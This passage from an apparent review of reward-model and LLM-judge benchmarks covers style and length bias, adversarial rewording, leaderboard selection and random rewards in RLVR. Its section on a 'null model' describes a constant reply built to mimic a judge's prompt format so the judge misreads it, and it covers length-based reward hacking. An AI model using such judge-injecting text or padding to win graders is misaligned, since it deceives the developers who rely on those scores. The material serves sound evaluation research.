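Some of these cues could raise scores well above 50%. If every Safety pair counts equally, a rule that always prefers a refusal would score 490 / 740, or 66%. In Reasoning, maths and code each make up half the score, so a model that recognised human writing perfectly but guessed on code would score about 75% without checking any calculations. These figures are upper estimates of what the cues could give, not measurements of what any reward model does, but they show that 50% is too low a baseline for these sections.

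Chat Hard gives some evidence that reward models use surface cues. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat but 57.2% on Chat Hard. On one subset, where the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt, it scored 31.3%. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so some feature of the rejected answers must have raised their scores. Most reward models that Lambert and colleagues tested had difficulty with pairs like these, where both answers are similar in style. An answer-only model would be a useful baseline here, because the main fault in the rejected answer can't be detected without the prompt.

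RewardBench's overall score can also hide a strong preference for length. Mao and colleagues built a training set from SHP in which the preferred answer was longer in 80% of pairs. A model trained on it averaged 50.6, close to the 52.0 of their model trained on original SHP pairs. It scored 78.0 on Chat and 29.8 on Chat Hard, but the model trained on original pairs showed almost the same pattern, with 84.9 and 31.3, so neither the average nor the difference between the two sections would have identified the biased training set.

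### Overlap with training data

RewardBench originally had a fifth section, Prior Sets, which was made of test pairs from older preference datasets and counted half as much as the other sections. Lambert and colleagues report that two of the models that scored well on it, UltraRM-13b and PairRM-hf, had been trained on the training portions of the same datasets. The test pairs were held back, so this isn't contamination in the strict sense. But the models could still learn the labellers' habits and any cues that the training and test pairs share, as the reward models for images did.

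Training on those datasets doesn't explain all the high scores. The Starling models were not trained on them, and Starling-RM-34B still scored 71.4% on Prior Sets, close to the best models' 75%. Chat models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, did much worse. Tulu 2 70B, for example, scored 52.8% on Prior Sets but 97.5% on Chat. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the older test sets need more research.

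### What RewardBench 2 changed

Malik and colleagues responded to several of these problems in RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly new, with answers from 20 models and some written by people. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In the first five areas, each prompt has one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%.

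The method for making wrong answers varies by task. For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checks which answers comply. For mathematics, the researchers verified every example by hand. For staying on topic, a language model slightly rewrites the prompt, and its answers to the rewritten versions serve as wrong answers to the original. This makes it harder to pick the right answer without reading the prompt, as in Chat Hard.

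For questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the benchmark requires a reward model to score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also checks that the gap in score between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green" therefore loses credit even if it scores both above "brown".

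Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Huang and colleagues list scores of 95.1 on RewardBench and 76.5 on RewardBench 2 for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, one of the best reward models on both. Guessing also scores lower on RewardBench 2, but that explains only part of the drop. If 25% is a fair estimate of chance for the whole new benchmark, the model covered about 69% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, down from about 90% on the original.

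The four-way format doesn't remove shortcuts. If the correct answer is the longest of the four, a rule that prefers longer answers still picks it. In the factual questions, some of the wrong answers come from models told to make subtle errors, and those instructions may affect the style as well as the facts. Malik and colleagues describe each safety example as one response that does not comply and three that do. If the correct answer is always the one that doesn't comply, a rule that prefers refusals could do very well there. The safety examples would then have no equivalent of the 250 pairs that penalise this rule in the original benchmark.

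The new prompts also protect against only some kinds of overlap. The check covered twenty existing evaluations of language models, not the datasets that developers use to train reward models. It was meant to keep the benchmark independent of the tests that researchers later use to grade trained policies. Most prompts came from unreleased conversations, so earlier reward models were unlikely to have trained on them, but that protection weakens once the benchmark is public.

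## How can a test separate content from style in a reward model?

Partial-input baselines show which cues a dataset contains, but not how much a particular reward model relies on them. To measure that, researchers can edit an answer and see how its score changes. An edit that makes a correct answer wrong should lower the score, and one that only changes the layout should have little effect.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward model scoring a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. The model scored the correct explanation 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different quantum effect, made the explanation wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66, so a few extra words affected the score far more than the error did.

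### Right and wrong answers in three styles

RM-Bench applies this idea to 1,327 prompts. In most of the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer, so a reward model can't find the correct one by recognising the style of a stronger model, as it might on RewardBench. For the chat prompts, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to pick one right and one wrong. Safety is a partial exception, because an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers to dangerous requests.

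Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o first wrote a detailed answer with Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. It then removed the formatting to make a plain version, and summarised the plain version to make a concise one. Correct chat answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 when concise.

Each answer comes in three styles, so each prompt has nine possible pairs. The table shows the accuracy of a hypothetical reward model that scores answers only on style. It always scores the more elaborate answer higher and picks at random when the styles match.

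| Correct answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, and hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above it. The style-follower therefore scores 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard. Its overall average is 50%, the same as random guessing, so the average alone would not reveal its preference for style.

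Real reward models respond to both content and style. Suppose a model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.6 for each step up in style. It ranks every easy and normal pair correctly. Among the hard pairs, it ranks a concise correct answer (1) above a detailed wrong one (0.6), and a detailed correct answer (1.6) above a wrong one with Markdown (1.2). But it ranks a concise correct answer (1) below a wrong one with Markdown (1.2), so its hard accuracy is 67%. If each step in style were worth 0.4, every correct answer would outscore every wrong one and hard accuracy would be 100%. A model can therefore get a perfect score while still rewarding style, as long as style never outweighs correctness.

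### Scores on RM-Bench

When Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, the one with the best average scored below chance on the hard pairs. Scores have since risen considerably. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, which people and language models selected from a pool of 40 million. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists scores for several reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge, including RM-R1 and BR-RM.

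| Reward model | Reported by | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues | 70.1% | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | Liu and colleagues | 64.9% | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 64.8% | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 75.4% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
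| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-14B | *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* | 83.9% | 89.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* | 85.0% | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 92.8% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 96.0% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average and similar normal accuracy. They differ mainly in style bias, with BTRM strongly favouring elaborate answers and SOLAR mildly favouring plain ones.

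The newest models have smaller gaps between easy and hard accuracy and higher normal accuracy, so they have become both less sensitive to style and better at recognising errors. Small differences between rows from different papers mean little, though, because reported scores for the same model can differ widely. Liu and colleagues report a hard accuracy of 50.7% for InternLM2-20B, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 62.8%.

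Hard accuracy can also improve without any improvement in judging content. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on about 75,000 preference pairs. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on RM-Bench, then retrained it with weights chosen to make it worse on the benchmark's easy pairs and better on its hard ones. On the chat prompts, hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, but normal accuracy only rose from 73.2% to 74.3%. The model had largely lost its preference for style and was about as good at spotting errors as before.

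On code, the same model's normal accuracy was 52.2%, close to guessing. If a model can't distinguish working code from buggy code, ignoring style can only raise its hard accuracy to about 50%. The new weights had almost no effect on this model's hard accuracy, which stayed at 29%.

The weights also lowered accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, from 92.2% to 75.4% when the two responses had matching styles. The correct choice on these questions is to answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Those pairs teach a model to prefer longer answers, but also to prefer helping over refusing.

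### Rewording the test

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 changes to the pairs in RewardBench. Most of the changes affect both answers equally, so the better answer should still score higher even if a change makes the writing worse. The table shows the accuracy of three reward models before and after some of these changes.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
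|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answers | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Prompt and answers paraphrased by a language model | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Some letters replaced with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in maths | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| The comment "bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
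| "Bad" after every line of the correct program, "good" after every line of the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Each program followed by the other one | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |

In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution always has it under a heading that reads "Answer". Always choosing the boxed answer would therefore get every pair right. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy fell by 22 points to 73%, which is still too high for a model relying on the box alone. InternLM2 doesn't seem to have relied on the box at all.

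The last two changes are deliberately adversarial. A comment that calls working code bad makes a false claim about the code, which might make a human reviewer hesitate too. In the last row, both answers contain the same two programs in opposite orders, but only the first program in each answer runs. The Skywork model scored 15% here, so it usually preferred the answer in which the buggy program runs. Paraphrases and lookalike letters are more natural tests of sensitivity to wording, and all three models lost accuracy on both.

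Rewording can also raise accuracy. When Wu and colleagues added meaningless phrases such as "and true is true", the accuracy of the reward model QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 71% to 83%. Rewording can also change how models rank. The classifier with the best original accuracy was no longer the best of the seven after 18 of the 28 changes.

The same problem affects reward models that judge from a recording whether a robot followed an instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes tests that reword the instruction. The rewording changed the judgements of many general-purpose models, while two models trained specifically to score robot behaviour were much more stable. Some models were accurate on average but inconsistent across wordings, and others were consistently wrong, so accuracy and consistency need to be measured separately.

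### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For each answer y to a prompt x, with a rating s in the training data and a paraphrase ỹ, training minimises

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term penalises scores that differ from the rating, and the second penalises a gap between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase. The second term's weight, α, is 10. If the rating is 3 and the model scores the answer 3 and the paraphrase 2, the penalty is 0 + 10 × 1 = 10. A constant reward would make the second term zero, so the first term is needed to rule out that trivial solution.

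On Chat Hard, the section of RewardBench with polished but wrong answers, an ordinary reward model fell from 70.6% to 54.1% when the pairs were changed. The new model fell about half as much, from 66.4% to 57.7%. Slightly more than half of the difference between the two drops came from the new model's lower starting score, and the rest came from its higher final score. On the safety pairs, the new model scored lower than the ordinary one both before the changes (78.9% compared with 84.6%) and after them (73.1% compared with 75.3%). Wu and colleagues point out that the training data had no dedicated safety examples.

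Training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of changes. On Chat Hard, those changes lowered the ordinary model's score by an average of 17.1 points and the new model's by 8.9. Oddly, the drop for paraphrases themselves hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

To see whether the new reward model led to better answers, Wu and colleagues drew 64 answers to each prompt and had each reward model choose one. They also fine-tuned a language model on answers chosen this way. A judge, Llama-3-70B, preferred the new reward model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. Because judges often favour longer answers, the researchers repeated the test on only those pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The new reward model's choices won 58% and 57% of these comparisons on the two prompt sets, and the language model fine-tuned on its choices won 52%.

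This makes length an unlikely explanation for the first two results, but each rate comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons. That gives a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 points, so the 52% could easily be chance. The check also doesn't cover other biases the judge may have, such as a preference for certain formatting. The judge, Llama-3-70B, also wrote the training paraphrases, so a different judge would have been more convincing.

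### Comparing reward models with people

A reward model that gives lists higher scores may have learned that people like lists. Testing whether a model favors a feature more than people do requires comparing its scores with human judgments on the same edited pairs of responses.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers in which one answer had more of it. They had three people vote on each pair, and also tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

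They measured skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the majority of people. A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. For example, if people and a model each prefer the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs, they could still disagree about every pair.

On average, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The judges preferred flattering answers in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

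Lists were different because people liked them about as much as the reward models did. The models preferred the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and disagreed with people on only about 13% of pairs. But two judges who each chose the list at random 89.5% of the time would disagree on only about 19% of pairs. The reward models had learned the general preference for lists, but the result is only weak evidence that they could distinguish useful lists from unhelpful ones.

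Some of these preferences probably come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, a slight imbalance that the reward models seem to have amplified.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of a feature. This lowered average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in RewardBench scores. Miscalibration fell most for jargon and vagueness. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the training reduced a preference that had already matched people's. It also rose for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already favored flattery less than people did and the new pairs widened that gap.

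*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that may avoid some of this overcorrection. It learns a separate correction for each feature and chooses which ones to apply to a new dataset, without retraining the reward model. Across five reward models, it raised average scores on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. It also reduced needless length and flattery in the answers the reward models selected.

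All these tests look for a bias that somebody has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searched for unknown ones and found six possible biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model. Fine-tuning three reward models on pairs built from such biases improved their results on two tests of bias.

### When an edit changes more than style

A paired test can mislead if an edit changes more than the feature being tested. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its spelling, and the reward model may be responding to the spelling. To address this, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method from *RATE* (2024) that rewrites the answer twice. The language model first lengthened the answer, then shortened the long version. The researchers compared the two rewrites and ignored the original. Suppose the original scores 2.0, the long rewrite 2.6 and the short rewrite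 2.4. Comparing the long rewrite with the original would give an effect of 0.6 for length, but 0.4 of that comes from the rewriting itself and only 0.2 from length. The method works if both rewrites introduce the same side effects.

*DynaCF* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, using fixed rules to make small substitutions. It discards edits that stray too far from the original and requires edits to maths and code to keep details such as the numbers. These restrictions protect the content but limit the test to simple changes in wording.

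RM-Bench is vulnerable to this problem because its concise answers are summaries. Cutting a chat answer from 351 tokens to 40 removes much of its information, and a reader might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one small mistake to a correct summary. A summary of a wrong answer could also leave out the mistake, so that neither answer is wrong. Some failures on hard pairs may therefore be defensible. This matters less for normal accuracy, where both answers have gone through the same process.

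A published test can also become a training target. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to calculate their weights and to measure the result, so the rise in hard accuracy partly reflects how well they fitted the test. They checked the model on RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell by 1.4 points, although they had also consulted that benchmark when choosing their settings. A second version, with separate targets for each of five kinds of prompt in RM-Bench, raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

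The high scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2* are less likely to come from fitting one test, because the same models also did well on six other benchmarks, and the best of them scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2. However, their training pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and RM-Bench takes many of its prompts from public collections such as AlpacaEval and the MATH problem set, so the two may overlap. Testing the models on new prompts, edited in the same way, would show how much of the improvement carries over.

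## Can a model that ignores the question win a judged comparison?

A language model that judges chatbots' answers can favour long or heavily formatted text, as a reward model can, but it can also fail much more seriously by preferring a reply that ignores the question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a null model, which gives the same reply to every question, could match or beat the best real models on three popular benchmarks.

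### How verdicts become scores

| Benchmark | Questions | What the judge does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | Compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | Compares the answer with one from an older GPT-4 | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | Rates the answer on its own | Average rating from 1 to 10 |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the reference model's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities over all questions. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three questions would give a win rate of 50%, the same as the reference model scores against itself.

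Papers on preference training rely on these benchmarks because they are quick and cheap. Collecting enough human votes on a new model can take weeks or months. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) puts the cost of testing a model at $10 on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval 2.0 and $25 on Arena-Hard-Auto. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several preference-training methods, uses AlpacaEval 2.0, for example.

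The benchmarks also rank models much as people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order, between a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers. But *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of progress. A benchmark that ranks strong and weak models correctly can also be unreliable for comparing two training methods whose scores differ by a few points.

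### One reply for every question

Zheng and colleagues first tried replies that contained only self-praise or a request for a high rating. These got win rates below 1% from the AlpacaEval judge. The replies that worked imitated the format of the judge's prompt. A judge receives its instructions, the question and the answers as one stretch of text, and the imitation caused the judge to confuse these parts.

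The researchers wrote one such reply by hand for each benchmark and then improved it with an automatic search. They assumed the test questions were secret, so they used questions from a public dataset for the search. The table compares the null model's scores with the best verified scores before October 2024. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

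| | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified score | 51.3% | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Null model, reply written by hand | 59.5% | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, reply improved by search | 76.9% | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

The judge in all these tests was GPT-4-1106-Preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The null model's 0.4-point lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is within the margin of error, but a model that doesn't answer any of the questions should have scored close to zero.

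Zheng and colleagues also tested two open models as judges on AlpacaEval 2.0. The handwritten reply had length-controlled win rates of 2.9% with Llama-3-8B and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. Using search to optimize the reply against each judge raised these rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. Llama-3-70B had agreed with the majority of human annotators on 68.8% of ordinary comparisons, almost as often as a GPT-4 judge (69.2%). Agreement with people on ordinary answers is therefore poor evidence that a judge will score down a reply designed to exploit it.

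### Defences and newer judges

AlpacaEval already shuffles the order of the two answers, but the null model's reply worked in either position. Zheng and colleagues tested two further defences. One was to keep the judge's exact prompt secret and publish only paraphrases. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, a reply developed on paraphrased prompts still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1% on the original. The other was a filter that rejects text a small language model finds improbable. The researchers set its threshold to accept every answer from the reference model, and the handwritten reply passed too.

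A simpler check, such as reading the answers, would catch a pure null model because its answers are all the same. That check would not be enough to catch a model that adds the deceptive text to real answers. When Zheng and colleagues added their deceptive text to GPT-3.5's answers, the win rate rose above 90%.

Arena-Hard-Auto has since changed its questions and judges. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative writing prompts in version 2.0, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and an option to control for style. The new questions offer little protection, since the original attack never used the test questions. Style control adjusts for features such as length, but the null model didn't win because of those features. The new judges may be harder to fool, but testing them with the old reply wouldn't show this, because Llama-3-70B also seemed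 almost immune until the researchers searched for a reply that worked on it.

The null model's high score was worthless, but that doesn't mean published scores usually are. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce a reply like the null model's by accident, and self-praise alone did not work. Models much more commonly gain a judge's approval by writing longer answers.

### A reward for length alone

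Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the gain from preference training a reward for length could reproduce. They began with versions of Llama-7B, a small language model, that had learned to follow instructions from examples. They then trained each one further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using either a reward model trained on preference pairs or this formula:

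$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length. With a target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, regardless of content. Answers longer than the target also score less than 1.

Both kinds of training penalized the model for drifting too far from the starting model's way of writing. The researchers also tried the length reward without this penalty. As a baseline, they drew eight answers from the starting model, with no further training, and kept the longest.

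The experiments used three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack has technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI's models compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 questions per dataset. The table shows win rates, with average answer lengths, in tokens, in brackets.

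| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no penalty for drifting | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the learned reward and the length reward are effectively tied on all three datasets. A win rate of 58% is therefore very weak evidence that the learned reward captured what people wanted.

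The judge responded to more than length, though. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length reward wrote an average of 18 more tokens than the starting model and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight answers added 41 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. The length-trained policies may have improved in ways that people would value too, but their reward contained no information about which answers people had preferred, so the benchmark could not show that preference learning caused the improvement.

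Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the rise in the learned reward model's scores came from something other than length. They grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared scores before and after training within each range. Gains within ranges made up 2% of the total rise on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because training made answers so much longer that few ranges contained answers from both before and after. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the initial model, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

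Some of the extra length was unnecessary. When the researchers rescaled the learned rewards during training on WebGPT, the average answer fell from 230 tokens to 128, and the new policy still won 49% of comparisons with the original one. But none of their changes worked on every dataset, and answers were always longer than the starting model's.

These were small models from 2023, and the result may not hold for stronger reward models. A policy trained for length is still a useful trivial baseline for any method that reports win rates, and it is harder to beat than the untrained starting model.

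### Correcting a win rate for length

AlpacaEval's original win rate was easy to change without changing the model. Dubois and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.3% against its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise. They used a regression to separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. In simplified notation, the probability that the tested model wins on question x is

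$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = a + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + d_x$$

The number a measures the model's general advantage over the reference model, and d adjusts for the difficulty of the question. The middle term is the effect of length, which depends on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by s, the standard deviation of that difference over all questions. Because tanh flattens out, going from long to extremely long barely changes this term. The regression estimates φ from whether the model wins more often on the questions where its answer is longer.

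Suppose a is 0.2, φ is 1 and d is 0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, z is 0.96 and the predicted chance of winning is 72%. Setting the length difference to zero lowers z to 0.2 and the chance to 55%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these adjusted probabilities over all questions.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% with the detailed instruction and 41.9% with the concise one. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 and reversed some comparisons. A preference-trained version of Mistral that picked the best of 16 answers had beaten Claude 3 Opus by 34.9% to 29.0%, but after the correction it trailed by 30.0% to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained on human preferences lost the most places, which fits the idea that such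 training had exploited the judge's bias towards length.

The correction has several limits:

- It removes credit for useful detail as well as padding, because the regression cannot tell them apart.
- It has little to work with if a model's answers are always much longer than the reference answers. The regression needs variation in length to separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage.
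- It leaves other biases in place, such as a judge's preference for lists or for its own answers. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding these to the regression as extra terms.
- It can be a target for manipulation. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only some of the best ones whole. The regression then blamed the losses on shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a restriction on φ, which reduced this to 12.2%.

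The null model benefited from the same weakness. Its replies were short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

The correction would probably not expose Singhal and colleagues' length-trained policy on WebGPT either. That policy's answers were only slightly longer than the starting model's, and choosing longer answers did not help by itself. If the gain came from more descriptive writing, much of the gain would remain after the regression set the length difference to zero.

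### Style in human votes

A null model would do badly with human voters, who would see that it had not answered their question. But style also affects their votes. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote on which is better. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into one score for each language model, rather than a score for each answer.

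In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang controlled for answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each measure, they divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so that 20 tokens against 40 counts as a larger difference than 500 against 520. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect.

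The three researchers point out that this analysis uses observed votes and does not vary style experimentally. A worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so the regression may count part of the improvement as style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the website also began adjusting some votes for a bias towards the answer on the left and for an advantage to models from the organisation whose model had written earlier parts of the conversation.

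### Publishing only the best of many scores

A developer can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Because every score contains some random error, the highest of several scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

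To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. But the same margin implies that the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 20-point lead over another would win about 53% of votes between them.

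The paper's larger estimates come from simulation and are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that any developer could test several versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to it.

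Arena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the advantage of choosing a version that suits the website's voters. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but that depends on whether those voters want the same things as other users.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard differed from the released one because Meta had customised it for human preference. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Under the policy that Arena updated in April 2026, developers must confirm in writing that they will release the version they test, and Arena removes models that turn out to differ.

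Singh and colleagues also found that training on Chatbot Arena data could raise scores on a judged benchmark. They varied the share of this data while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that this was weak evidence about its leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge. Even so, in papers that report Arena-Hard scores, a method can appear better simply because its training data contained more questions like those in the test.

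## Why can random rewards raise a language model's test score?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model with a reward based on checking its final answer rather than on people's preferences. For a maths problem, a program compares the answer with a known solution and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. RLVR matters here because it provides the clearest case of an uninformative reward passing a standard test. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model at random, and its score rose almost three-quarters as much as with correct rewards.

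### Training on coin tosses

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, several times on the same problems, changing only the reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder contest for high school students. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

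| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Wrong-answer | One particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format | Any answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 | +10.3 |

The wrong answers in the second row were the ones the model gave most often. Shao and colleagues suggest two ways rewarding them could help. Many are close to the right answer, so the reward may reinforce reasoning that is mostly correct. To earn the reward, the model also has to state its answer in a form the checker can read, which the format reward encourages too. Neither explanation applies to rewards assigned by coin toss.

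Other models responded differently. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. The OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct rewards. With spurious rewards, they and Meta's Llama 3 models gained little or got worse.

### Why a random reward should teach nothing

Shao and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The model writes 16 answers, and each receives a reward r. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage:

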